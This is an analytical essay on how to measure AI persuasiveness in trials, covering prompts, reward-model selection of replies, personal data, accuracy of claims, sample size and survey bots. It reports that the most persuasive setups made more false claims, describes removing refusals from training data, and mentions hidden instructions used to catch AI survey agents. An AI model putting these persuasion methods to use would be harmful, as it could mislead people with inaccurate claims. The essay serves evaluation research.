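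In the fourth experiment, participants talked with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or with an AI about a neutral topic, and then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers had told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

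Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude's lead of 14.7 pence has a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give, and the average donor gave more.

The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio is much less certain than the AI's lead in pence, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. By a rough calculation, the true ratio could be close to two or above ten.

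The experiment also took the canvassers out of their usual work, which presumably involves much more talking than typing. The researchers limit their conclusion to text conversations between strangers, and accept that a friend or a family doctor might do better. Even so, the result is stronger evidence than a win over random laypeople. A political campaign or a fraudster can already hire people, so the worry is whether a model would serve them better than the best people they could hire.

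### What has to be held equal

Two arms of a trial can differ in many ways besides who wrote the message. The colorectal trial matched the single AI message to the expert page in length, reading time and facts, which is an unusually careful match. But the AI's text was easier to read, at about a ninth-grade level, while the expert page was closer to eleventh grade. The AI also had personal data about each reader, and the experts had none.

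*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes a way to separate the effect of the writer from the effect of personal data. The researchers randomised whether participants debated a human or GPT-4 and, separately, whether the opponent could see the participant's demographic details. When the AI and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with the details was the more persuasive one 64.4% of the time. Because some humans had the details and some GPT-4 opponents did not, the researchers could check how much of this advantage came from the model and how much from the data. The equivalent in the colorectal trial would be to add the missing untailored AI message and an expert page in several versions for different readers.

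Length is harder to match in conversation than on a page. In the quiz study, Claude's messages were more than twice as long as the human ones, and it sent more of them, so it wrote more than five times as many words in total. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude won because it expressed more conviction. That may be so, but the extra text could also have contributed. In the experiments against debaters, the AI won despite using fewer emphatic words than people did.

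Asking a model to be brief does not settle the matter, because some models write too much and others too little. In the debaters' second experiment, the researchers corrected for this by resetting the requested length every day. If *E* is the average length they want, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the data already collected, the next target is

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

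Suppose they want an average of 51 words, and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data. The target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If the model meets that target, the overall average will be 51.

This matches the length of each message but not of the whole conversation. Conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the slowed AI and 4.7 with the coached debaters. The AI wrote about a quarter more words in total (turns multiplied by words per turn), so the tie may slightly overstate how persuasive it is relative to the debaters.

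Trial arms can also differ in what participants are told about the source of the text, which is easy to overlook. Sehgal and colleagues told participants in the chatbot arm that they would be talking to an AI, but did not tell readers of the single message or the expert page where their text came from. The chatbot arm therefore differed from the single-message arm in both format and disclosure. The conversation itself may have worked better than the result suggests if knowing about the AI made people more sceptical, or worse if it made them more trusting. Telling only a random half of each AI arm that they were dealing with an AI could have separated the effects of format and disclosure.

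Withholding the source of a message does not ensure that people in every arm believe the same thing about it. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers only that their partner could be a human or an AI. About 91% of those paired with Claude thought they were talking to an AI, as did about 51% of those paired with a human. Researchers can at best give every arm the same information and ask people at the end what they believed.

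### Whether to hold the model back

One objection to matching length and speed is that it removes one of the model's main advantages over people, the ability to write 300 relevant words in under a second. Someone using a chatbot to win an election or empty a person's bank account would not make it wait a minute and a half before each short reply. An evaluation that imposes such a delay could show a tie with human experts even though the model would beat them comfortably in real use.

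The objection is right about risk, since testing the unrestricted AI shows what would happen if someone replaced a human persuader with a model in text chat. Testing the slowed AI shows whether the model is also better when it can write no more, and no faster, than a person, and so far it isn't. If the lead depends on volume, it may shrink in spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 300 words in a second, or on a platform that limits message length. If a future model beat experts even with short, slow messages, that would suggest it had improved in some way other than supplying more facts.

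An evaluator worried about misuse should therefore treat the unrestricted model as the main arm and use the slowed one to help explain the result. The human arm should be realistic too. In these experiments, human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply, and nobody could paste text, a rule meant to keep out AI-written arguments. The researchers acknowledge that this may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can paste in prepared answers. A real canvasser working by text could keep a file of good replies, and a debater with eight hours of research could paste in the best of it. The AI's lead over professionals working without these restrictions could therefore be smaller than 4.6 or 5.9 points.

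## Getting the model's best attempt

Sehgal and colleagues wrote one prompt for each of their two AI arms, left GPT-4.1's settings at their defaults and showed participants its first output. This is a sensible way to test messages for patients, because a health service needs text that is accurate, cheap and easy for clinicians to check. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that a service could generate a library of messages in advance, then validate and reuse them.

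An evaluation of persuasive capability is meant to measure how persuasive a model could be if someone tried hard to make it so. A fraudster or a political campaign could try dozens of prompts, keep the ones that worked and perhaps retrain the model. AI researchers call this work elicitation, which covers the prompting, training and setup used to draw out a model's best performance.

A model's capability is its largest true effect across all the setups that someone could realistically use. The true effect with one untuned prompt is therefore a lower bound on capability, for the same kind of people and the same outcome. The effect measured in a trial can still be higher than the true effect, by chance or because of demand effects.

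### What the Levers study varied

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how much the setup matters. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments with 19 models and 707 political positions, such as that Britain should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They report 76,977 participants, but this counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part.

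British adults answered three questions about a position, each on a scale from 0 to 100, then chatted with an AI that argued for that position and answered the questions again. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Most people in the control arm chatted with an AI about something non-political, such as cats or working from home.

Software chose each participant's model, its prompt and its access to personal data in separate random draws, so one conversation could count towards several comparisons. To measure the effect of a prompt, for example, the researchers compared everyone whose model had received it with everyone whose model had received a basic prompt, regardless of which model it was.

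### Bigger models and persuasion training

Every company trains its models differently, so comparing released models mixes the effect of size with the effect of training. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, the same further training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for the original training added 1.8 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3). The smallest model shifted opinions by about 1 point and the largest by nearly 9.

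Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version and 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger. The sizes of these commercial models are estimates, and the paper's tables list two sizes for GPT-4o that differ fourfold.

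The researchers also tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. One was to pick about 9,000 earlier conversations in which people's opinions had moved more than expected, and train models to imitate the AI's writing in them.

The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the persuading model drafted 12 replies (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted score. For two of the open models, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a version with neither method, one of them or both.

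Imitation added 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the reward model added 2.3. The paper's headline gain of 51% comes from the smaller of the two models, Llama 3.1 8B, whose effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points. That made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B gained 28%. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, on top of an effect of 9.8, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the reward model's choice to matter much.

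Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that future gains in persuasion are more likely to come from post-training, meaning any training after the initial phase, than from larger models. For commercial models, their evidence is mainly a direct comparison of the two versions of GPT-4o. These differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. But OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, and it may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive. The researchers' own persuasion training gave commercial models less than the 1.6 points they would predict from a tenfold increase in computing power. Better persuasion training is probably possible, since the reward model could choose only between replies to the same prompt.

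### Prompts, personal data and conversation

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts, including a basic one that told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The best, an information prompt, told the model to lead with strong evidence, concentrate on facts the person was unlikely to know, cite studies and avoid emotional appeals. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, a gain of 27%. The AI later used this strategy against the debaters and canvassers.

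Most of the other strategies, drawn from research on political persuasion, did little. Storytelling made no difference. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out people's views and reflects them back before arguing, was 1.5 points worse than the basic prompt. A check of 1,000 conversations suggested that the models had mostly followed their instructions, so failure to follow them probably doesn't explain the poor results. These techniques may still work better for human persuaders, whom people may find more empathetic.

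Personal data helped surprisingly little. About half the models received information about the person they were talking to. In the first experiment this was the person's initial rating and written reasons for it, and later experiments added details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. The average gain was 0.4 points (95% interval 0.2 to 0.6), and every version of the method gained less than one point.

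This is good evidence that a handful of personal details doesn't make an AI much more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about what a company could do with years of someone's messages. The estimate also covers only conversations, where a model can learn about people by asking them. Personal data may matter more in a single message, because its writer can't ask questions.

Conversation itself made a larger difference. A 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it shifted them by 2.9 points more than the message did. With GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more. But most people can read 200 words in about a minute, so people in the conversation arms also spent much longer on the subject and saw much more text. The single message in the colorectal trial was more than three times as long, which may be one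 reason Sehgal and colleagues detected no advantage for conversation.

To estimate what all the best choices could achieve together, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each conversation would be from its setup alone. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, the actual effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setup. Some of that gap comes from using a better AI model rather than getting more out of the same one. In those 500 conversations, 30% of claims were also inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

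### More persuasive and less accurate

To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. In a sample of 198 messages, the model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate.

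The table shows the commercial models in the third experiment, with the information prompt and with the other seven prompts combined.

| Model | Effect, other prompts | Effect, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 points | 15.4 points | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points | 15.5 points | 82% | 72% |
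| Grok-3 | 9.0 points | 11.8 points | 73% | 45% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.5 points | 10.4 points | 90% | 84% |

The information prompt made every model more persuasive and less accurate. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive and less accurate than the older one. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

*How do AI models persuade?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the study with several universities, describes this pattern as consistent, but there were exceptions. Among the open models with identical training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Imitation training raised accuracy by 5 percentage points without making the models less persuasive. In the third experiment, the reward model made commercial models slightly more persuasive with no detectable loss of accuracy. So a more persuasive model is not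 necessarily less truthful, although some of the easiest ways to make a model more persuasive also make it less truthful.

Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. AISI suggests that accuracy may fall because a model trying to make many claims runs out of reliable ones and falls back on weaker material.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to test whether lying helps a model persuade by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and it became no more persuasive, but the increase was too small to settle the question. They also found no evidence that setups with more false claims were more persuasive once they allowed for the total number of claims. False claims could still do harm, because if replacing a true claim with a false one makes no difference, people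 are persuaded just as well by falsehoods. This would fit the experiments with debaters, in which the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

However, the number of claims can't fully explain how persuasive a model is. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and GPT-4.5 made 22, yet GPT-4.5 was more persuasive. Perhaps claims stop helping when more than half of them are wrong, or perhaps GPT-4.5's claims were better.

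A rule against false statements therefore changes what a trial measures. With the rule, the trial measures how persuasive the model is when instructed to be honest. Without it, the result is closer to what a dishonest user could achieve, but the evaluator has to correct any false beliefs participants form. A model can make false claims even when nobody tells it to lie. The information prompt asked for facts and evidence, and 38% of the newer GPT-4o's claims still failed the check. With or without the rule, evaluators should check the model's claims and report their accuracy beside the persuasive effect.

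### Was GPT-4.1 at its best in the colorectal trial?

The prompt in the colorectal trial was to write persuasive pamphlets, with no suggested strategy. When GPT-4.1 rated its own pamphlets, appeals to social norms, such as responsibility to one's family, averaged 2.1 out of 3, and factual information averaged 1.4. In the Levers study, a prompt based on social norms did no better than the basic prompt, while one based on information did much better. A prompt that put facts first might therefore have produced more persuasive pamphlets. This is only a guess, because the ratings are crude and people may respond differently to political arguments than to arguments about their own health.

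The chatbot's prompt may have been a worse choice. Motivational interviewing resembles deep canvassing, since both begin by drawing out the other person's views. Deep canvassing did worst of the eight prompts in the Levers study, and with the commercial models of the third experiment it did 3.5 points worse than the basic prompt. GPT-4.1 spent most of its turns teaching anyway, which may have limited any loss of persuasiveness. Still, an evaluator should not treat the chatbot's result as the most that GPT-4.1 could achieve in conversation.

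Sehgal and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because it was OpenAI's best non-reasoning model at the time and they wanted the AI arms to be as persuasive as possible. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so it could plan an argument, check it against the JAMA page and discard a weak draft. Using a non-reasoning model therefore probably lowered the estimate, if it had any effect. Reasoning is more likely to help with a pamphlet than with a chat, where people have to wait while the model reasons. The Levers study did not vary reasoning, so it does not measure the difference.

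The ban on false information probably did little to weaken the pamphlet, since it was short and the JAMA page gave GPT-4.1 enough true material to fill it. Using the default settings, such as the one for how much randomness goes into word choice, probably made little difference either. Drafting a dozen pamphlets and picking the best would have been a more promising change, though the small gains for commercial models in the Levers study suggest that it would not have changed the result much.

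Other choices probably raised the estimate. The JAMA text gave GPT-4.1 reliable material that a careless user might not supply, and the seven personal characteristics may have helped a little. Sehgal and colleagues also told people in the chatbot arm that they would talk to a "neutral, non-judgmental" AI, although it was instructed to persuade them. People who expect neutral information may be less guarded.

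A determined persuader could copy all of these advantages, so they don't undermine the lower bound, but they make the result a poor guide to what GPT-4.1 would achieve with a hurried prompt.

### When the model refuses

GPT-4.1 had no obvious reason to refuse to promote cancer screening, but a model might refuse to argue for something harmful. Suppose it refuses in 30% of conversations, with no effect on those people, and shifts opinions by 10 points in the rest. The average effect is then 7 points. That is a fair estimate of how far the released model would shift opinions with that prompt. But it understates the model's capability, because people can reword a request until the model agrees, or retrain an open model so that it stops refusing.

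The evaluator can't fix this by leaving out the conversations in which the model refused. The model may refuse more often on sensitive topics or with hostile participants, and the remaining participants would then no longer be comparable with the control arm. Refusals are better dealt with before the trial. Hackenburg and colleagues removed refusals from the conversations they used to train their open models, to make the models more compliant. A developer could go further and test a version of its model that hasn't been trained to refuse. Measuring the released model's propensity to persuade, or how often it agrees to do so, needs a separate test.

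### One prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each?

Giving every model the same prompt takes little work, is easy to repeat, and avoids the complaint that the evaluator worked harder on one model than on another, but the result can depend a lot on which prompt is used. In the third Levers experiment, GPT-4.5 was 5.1 points more persuasive than the August 2024 GPT-4o with the information prompt, and 2.0 points more persuasive with the other seven prompts. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference. An evaluator who had used only the information prompt would have reported more than twice as much progress between the two models as one who had used the other seven.

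The order of the models can change with the prompt too. The March 2025 GPT-4o was more than a point ahead of GPT-4.5 with the other prompts but level with it on the information prompt, although that shift is small enough to be chance. The best prompt can also vary. In the first set of conversations, which included many small models, a prompt based on parliamentary debate did slightly better than the information prompt. A fixed prompt may work well for the model the evaluator wrote it for but less well for a later one.

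Finding the best prompt for each model is closer to the real threat, since someone trying to persuade people wouldn't stick with a prompt that suits a different model. But the result then depends on how hard the evaluator searched for prompts. A company could try five prompts on its own model and fifty on a competitor's, then report that its own was less dangerous.

Choosing the prompt with the highest estimate also exaggerates its effect. Suppose that eight prompts are equally good and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 points, about the size of those in the Levers study. The highest of the eight estimates will be about 0.7 points too high on average, because the evaluator has picked the luckiest. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the prompt with one group of participants and measure its effect with another, but this takes more people. Testing eight prompts on 500 participants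 each would use 4,000 people per model before the main trial began. A reward model could reduce that number by screening out weak prompts first, though one trained on older models' conversations might score a new model's inaccurately.

A trial can give each model two arms, one with a prompt common to all the models and one with the model's own best prompt. The common prompt shows how the models respond to identical instructions. The evaluator finds each model's best prompt by the same procedure, with the same list of candidates, number of attempts and number of test participants. If there is money for only one arm per model, the model's own best prompt is the better choice for judging risk, because a common prompt could make a dangerous model look safe. The evaluator should pick that prompt by the outcome that matters, since the prompt that changes opinions most may not be the one that changes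 behaviour most.

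## Sample size, dropout and analysis

The number of participants a trial needs depends on how researchers will analyse the ratings. The colorectal trial's results change with choices that a reader could easily miss.

### The regression

The equation that Sehgal and colleagues used for baseline adjustment is a regression, which researchers fit to everyone's answers at once. Written with a separate term for each arm, it is

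final rating = *a* + *b* × first rating + *c*₁ × chatbot + *c*₂ × single message + *c*₃ × expert page + error.

Each arm's name stands for 1 if the participant was in that arm and 0 otherwise, so participants in the control arm have three zeros. The *c*s are therefore the treatment effects compared with the control. The slope, *b*, is 0.82 in the fitted equation, so the final rating tends to be 0.82 points higher for each extra point on the first rating. The error is the difference between a participant's actual final rating and the predicted one.

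Each estimated effect has a standard error, which shows how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the trial with new people. The textbook formula assumes that the errors have the same spread in every arm, but here the spread differed. Calculated from the published standard errors, the standard deviation of the errors was about 15 points in the control arm, 20 in the expert arm, 24 in the single-message arm and 27 in the chatbot arm. This makes sense because people in the control arm, who read about a cat and a dog, had little reason to change their answers, while the AI's arguments probably moved some people a lot and others not at all.

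Sehgal and colleagues used robust standard errors, which estimate the spread of outcomes from the data instead of assuming it is equal across arms. This lowers the standard error for the expert page against the control from about 2.0 points to 1.6, but raises it for the chatbot against the single message from about 2.1 to 2.4. Assuming equal spread would have made the comparison between the two AI arms look more precise than it was.

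The equation also adds the same number of points for everyone in an arm. That can't be true on a scale that stops at 100, since someone who starts at 95 can't gain 13 points. The estimates are reasonable averages, but they don't predict how any one person will respond.

### Correcting for a low start

By chance, people in the expert arm started with an average stool-test rating of 27.8, compared with 32.8 in the control arm, 34.1 in the single-message arm and 34.3 in the chatbot arm. By a rough calculation, four properly randomised arms of this size would differ at least this much slightly more than one time in ten, so the gap is no sign that the randomisation went wrong. But these different starting points mean that the AI's lead over the expert page depends on the method of analysis.

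| Method | Chatbot's lead over the expert page | Single message's lead over the expert page |
|---|---|---|
| Compare final ratings only | 11.6 points | 10.5 points |
| Compare changes (final minus first) | 5.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Baseline adjustment | 6.2 points | 5.3 points |

The chatbot arm started 6.5 points above the expert arm, and the three methods differ in how much of this gap they subtract. Comparing final ratings subtracts none of it, and comparing changes subtracts all of it. Baseline adjustment subtracts 82%, because that share of a difference in first ratings usually remains in the final ratings.

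Subtracting the whole gap overcorrects because of regression to the mean. In the control arm, the equation predicts a second answer of about 6 for someone who first answers 0 and about 88 for someone who first answers 100. An arm that starts low by chance therefore tends to catch up a little whatever its members read, and in an analysis of changes, this appears as an effect of the expert page.

Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show this by rearranging the regression:

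final rating − first rating = *a* + (*b* − 1) × first rating + effect of the arm + error.

Researchers who compare changes without adjusting for the first rating leave out the term with (*b* − 1), which is harmless only if the slope is exactly 1. Here *b* − 1 is −0.18, so they would understate the chatbot's lead by 0.18 × 6.5, or about 1.2 points, which accounts for the difference between 6.2 and 5.1. The adjusted figures therefore deserve more weight, and the single message's lead over the expert page is somewhat more secure than the analysis of changes suggests.

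*Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance* (Egbewale, Lewis and Sim, 2014) supports this choice with a simulation of 126,000 datasets that varied the effect, the initial gap between arms and the correlation between first and final scores. When the arms started unequal, comparing final scores and comparing changes gave errors in opposite directions, while baseline adjustment gave the right answer on average. Over many randomisations the initial gaps would cancel out and all three methods would be right on average, but researchers usually randomise only once.

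Baseline adjustment also makes a trial more precise. It multiplies the standard error by about √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between first and final ratings. In the colorectal trial *r* was roughly 0.77 for the stool test, so adjusting for a rating taken before the message improved precision about as much as recruiting two and a half times as many participants.

The arms also differed in education. About 15% of people in the control and expert arms had no education beyond high school, compared with about 8% in the AI arms. Sehgal and colleagues tested 13 characteristics, and the chance that at least one would look this uneven is about one in ten. Their second, more fully adjusted analysis does not list education among its characteristics. Education probably matters little once the equation includes the first rating, and anyone can check this with the team's published data.

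### How small an effect could the trial detect?

A trial's power is the chance that it will produce a significant result if there is a true effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With about 218 people in each arm and errors with a standard deviation of 21.5 points, the standard error of a difference between two arms is

21.5 × √(2/218) ≈ 2.1 points.

To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary by chance, so for 80% of them to clear that bar, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further away. This makes 2.8 standard errors in total, or about 5.8 points. The same reasoning gives the number of people needed in each arm to detect an effect of *D* points:

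2 × (2.8 × 21.5 / *D*)².

For an effect of 2 points, this comes to about 1,800 people per arm. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

The ratings in the two AI arms were more spread out than this calculation assumes. With their actual spread, a comparison between the two arms could reliably detect only differences of about 6.7 points or more, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 2,500 people per arm.

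The trial was therefore easily large enough to detect the AI's effect of about 13 points compared with the neutral story. It was only just large enough to detect the AI's lead over the expert page, so the estimates of that lead, 5.3 and 6.2 points, could be exaggerated. If the true lead were 4 points, a trial this large would find a significant lead about half the time, but only when chance pushed the estimate above 4.1, so the significant estimates would average nearly 6.

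Sehgal and colleagues planned for 1,096 participants, but reaching that number would not have solved the problem. They chose it to give 80% power for an overall test of whether all four arms had the same average. They assumed an effect size of *f* = 0.10, which means that the standard deviation of the four arms' true averages is a tenth of the standard deviation within the arms.

This value would arise, for example, if the control and expert arms had the same average and both AI arms were 0.2 standard deviations higher. The overall test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference among the four arms, even though the two AI arms had the same average. The plan therefore didn't ensure that the trial could detect a difference between the chatbot and the single message. With 274 people per arm, the smallest difference that the trial could reliably detect between two arms would have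 fallen only from 5.8 points to 5.1, on the simpler assumption of equal spread.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

In the first version of their paper, Sehgal and colleagues wrote that the single message "matches" the chatbot on stool-test intentions, and discussed the "equivalence" of the two formats. They based this on the lack of a significant difference between them, but a small enough trial will rarely find a significant difference even if a real one exists. In the revised paper, they say that the result does not show equal effectiveness.

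To show that a chatbot and a single message are about equally persuasive, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then run two tests, one to rule out that the chatbot is worse by at least the margin and one to rule out that it is better by at least the margin. Both tests have to succeed, which at the 5% level is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within the margin.

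Sehgal and colleagues added an exploratory equivalence test with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations of the errors, or 4.3 points for the stool test and 3.4 for colonoscopy. The chatbot was 0.9 points ahead on the stool test and 1.3 points behind on colonoscopy. The standard errors imply 90% intervals from −3.1 to 4.8 and from −4.5 to 1.9, respectively. Both intervals extend beyond the margin, so the trial showed neither that the formats differ nor that they are equivalent.

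The trial had very little chance of showing equivalence. Even if the two formats were exactly equal, the stool-test estimate would fall within the required 0.4 points or so of zero only about 12% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 590 people per arm. The 4.3-point margin is also generous. It is most of the single message's 5.3-point lead over the expert page, and it would be odd to treat 5.3 points as an important finding and 4.3 as nothing.

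This matters for AI evaluations because a developer may want to show that a new model is no more persuasive than an old one. If it only has to report "no significant difference", it has an incentive to run a small trial. A regulator or outside reviewer should ask the developer to choose a margin before seeing the data and to show that the interval stays below it.

### Two primary outcomes

The trial had two primary outcomes, so the AI had two chances to beat the expert page. If the outcomes were independent and the AI had no real advantage on either, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. The usual correction lowers the threshold for each outcome to 2.5%. The AI arms' leads on the stool test are still significant at that threshold, with *p*-values of about 0.005 for the chatbot and 0.011 for the single message.

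However, four arms allow six comparisons on each of the two outcomes, or twelve in total. Correcting for this by dividing the 5% threshold by twelve gives about 0.4%. Five of the six effects against the neutral story meet that threshold. Neither lead over the expert page does, though the chatbot's comes close. This correction is stricter than necessary because the comparisons overlap. Still, the evidence that AI text beats a neutral story is much stronger than the evidence that it beats the expert page. An evaluator can avoid arguments about the right correction by naming one outcome and one comparison as the main test in the pre-registration.

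### People who left and people the researchers removed

Dropout can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. In the colorectal trial, 2.0% of people in the control arm left before the final questions, compared with 7.3% in the single-message arm. People who quit halfway through a persuasive message may well be those it annoyed or bored. If so, results from the people who stayed would overstate the message's effect. The 315 people who never opened the main survey are less of a concern, since they hadn't seen any of the material.

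To check whether this difference in dropout had distorted the results, Sehgal and colleagues added back the 45 people who had left and used their first ratings as their final ones, which assumes the material had no effect on them. The single message's effect compared with the story fell from 12.9 points to 11.9, and its lead over the expert page fell from 5.3 to 4.8. Both differences remained significant.

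Carrying the first rating forward is a moderate assumption, because a message can also lower people's ratings. Suppose that everyone who left the single-message arm had started at its average of 34 and would have ended at zero. That would lower the arm's average by a further 0.073 × 34, or about 2.5 points. The effect compared with the story would still be above 9 points, so dropout alone can't explain it. But the lead over the expert page would shrink to a little over 2 points if nobody who left the expert arm had reacted as badly. Such a strong reaction is unlikely, but a few missing people can matter when the difference between arms is small.

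Researchers can cause the same problem by removing people. Sehgal and colleagues excluded 24 participants who failed an attention check, and one of the checks came after the material. A dull page may make people skim and fail that check, so the material can affect who is excluded. The analysis that added back the 45 people who left still excluded these 24. The study's registry entry also lists a rule about unusually fast finishers, which raises a similar problem. Chatbot conversations took longer than reading, so a single cut-off would mostly remove people from the other arms.

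An evaluator can avoid most of this by putting every attention check before the message and keeping everyone who passes. If a later check is necessary, the evaluator should report results with and without the people who fail it.

### Answers that didn't come from people

Online trials also depend on respondents being human. In 2025 Sean Westwood built an AI agent that could complete surveys and pass his attention checks. To estimate how common such agents are among survey respondents, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave a survey with 12 tests for AI to 211 people in person, to a range of AI agents and to samples from seven platforms.

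Five of the tests caught many agents and very few people. For example, one checked for unnatural typing patterns, and others used instructions in transparent text that software can read but people can't see. Among the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6.0% of respondents on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect and 41.0% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

The figure for Connect is the most relevant, because the colorectal paper names Connect as its recruitment platform. But the figure comes from only 205 respondents, and some of those who failed may have been humans who looked up or pasted in answers. The colorectal trial also ran earlier, in June 2025, and excluded people with poor scores on reCAPTCHA, Google's bot detector, which was one of the five effective tests. The true share of AI agents in the trial was therefore probably well below 10.8%.

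*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) found an even lower share of AI agents among 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. They made up at most 1% of respondents on every platform except Mechanical Turk, where they made up 11% to 16%. Differences between platforms in how carefully humans answered were a several times bigger problem.

One of the researchers, Andrew Gordon, works at Prolific, and another, David Rothschild, used to advise it. They disclose these ties in a separate paper, *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), which argues that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that tracks devices and behaviour over time. These ties are a reason for caution, but Zhang and colleagues also found no significant difference between Prolific's failure rate and that of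 people tested in person.

People can also take part themselves but ask a chatbot for help. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), several members of the colorectal team matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 study submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, only 1.0% of submissions involved it, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those submissions.

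Simple rating scales don't prevent this. About half of the affected submissions included AI help with ratings, multiple-choice questions or other restricted answers. The overall figure could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because all 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. It could also be too low, because the researchers couldn't see the workers' use of other AI tools.

Answers from AI agents can bias a treatment effect in either direction. If a tenth of the respondents are agents that give the same answers whatever they read, the measured effect shrinks by a tenth. But Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, warn that agents may respond differently across experimental conditions because of patterns learned in training.

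Suppose a message raises people's intentions by 10 points, but AI agents raise their ratings by 40 points after any persuasive text and don't change them after a neutral story. If agents make up 10% of the sample, the measured effect is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 points. If they make up 1%, it is 10.3 points. On current evidence, AI agents are unlikely to explain much of a 13-point effect measured on a good platform, but they could matter for differences of one or two points.

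An evaluator should use several detection tests and change them regularly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, an expert with full knowledge of the tests built an agent that was never caught. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so fraudsters had no reason to use it, but running costs may fall.

### From an odds ratio to 3,200 people

Among people who first rated their likelihood of having a colonoscopy at 50 or below, the odds of ending above 50 were 4.4 times as high with the single AI message as with the neutral story. In the revised paper, Sehgal and colleagues calculate that the message would move about 3,200 more of every 10,000 such people above 50, assuming that 20% would end there anyway.

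The result depends heavily on that assumption, because the same odds ratio gives different numbers with other starting points. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.4 gives odds of 1.1, which is a chance of 1.1/2.1, or 52%. The figure of 3,200 people comes from the increase from 20% to 52%.

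| Would cross without the message | Would cross with it | Additional people per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12% | 900 |
| 20% | 52% | 3,200 |
| 50% | 81% | 3,100 |
| 80% | 95% | 1,500 |

In the trial's control arm, only about 3% of people crossed the midpoint for colonoscopy. The first row is therefore closest to what happened, and the published illustration is more than three times as large. Sehgal and colleagues describe it as a back-of-the-envelope calculation about stated intentions. But in the first version of the paper, they also assumed that a third of those who crossed would be screened, which gave more than 1,000 additional screenings. With a starting point of 3%, the same assumption gives about 300.

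Counting people who cross a line also discards information. With the line at 50, someone who moves from 49 to 51 counts as a success, while someone who moves from 0 to 50 does not. The results also depend on where the line is. For the stool test, the chatbot's odds ratio compared with the control is 10.5 with the line at 25, 5.4 at 50 and 5.1 at 75. For colonoscopy, the chatbot does better than the expert page with the line at 50 but slightly worse at 75, where so few people crossed that the estimates are very imprecise.

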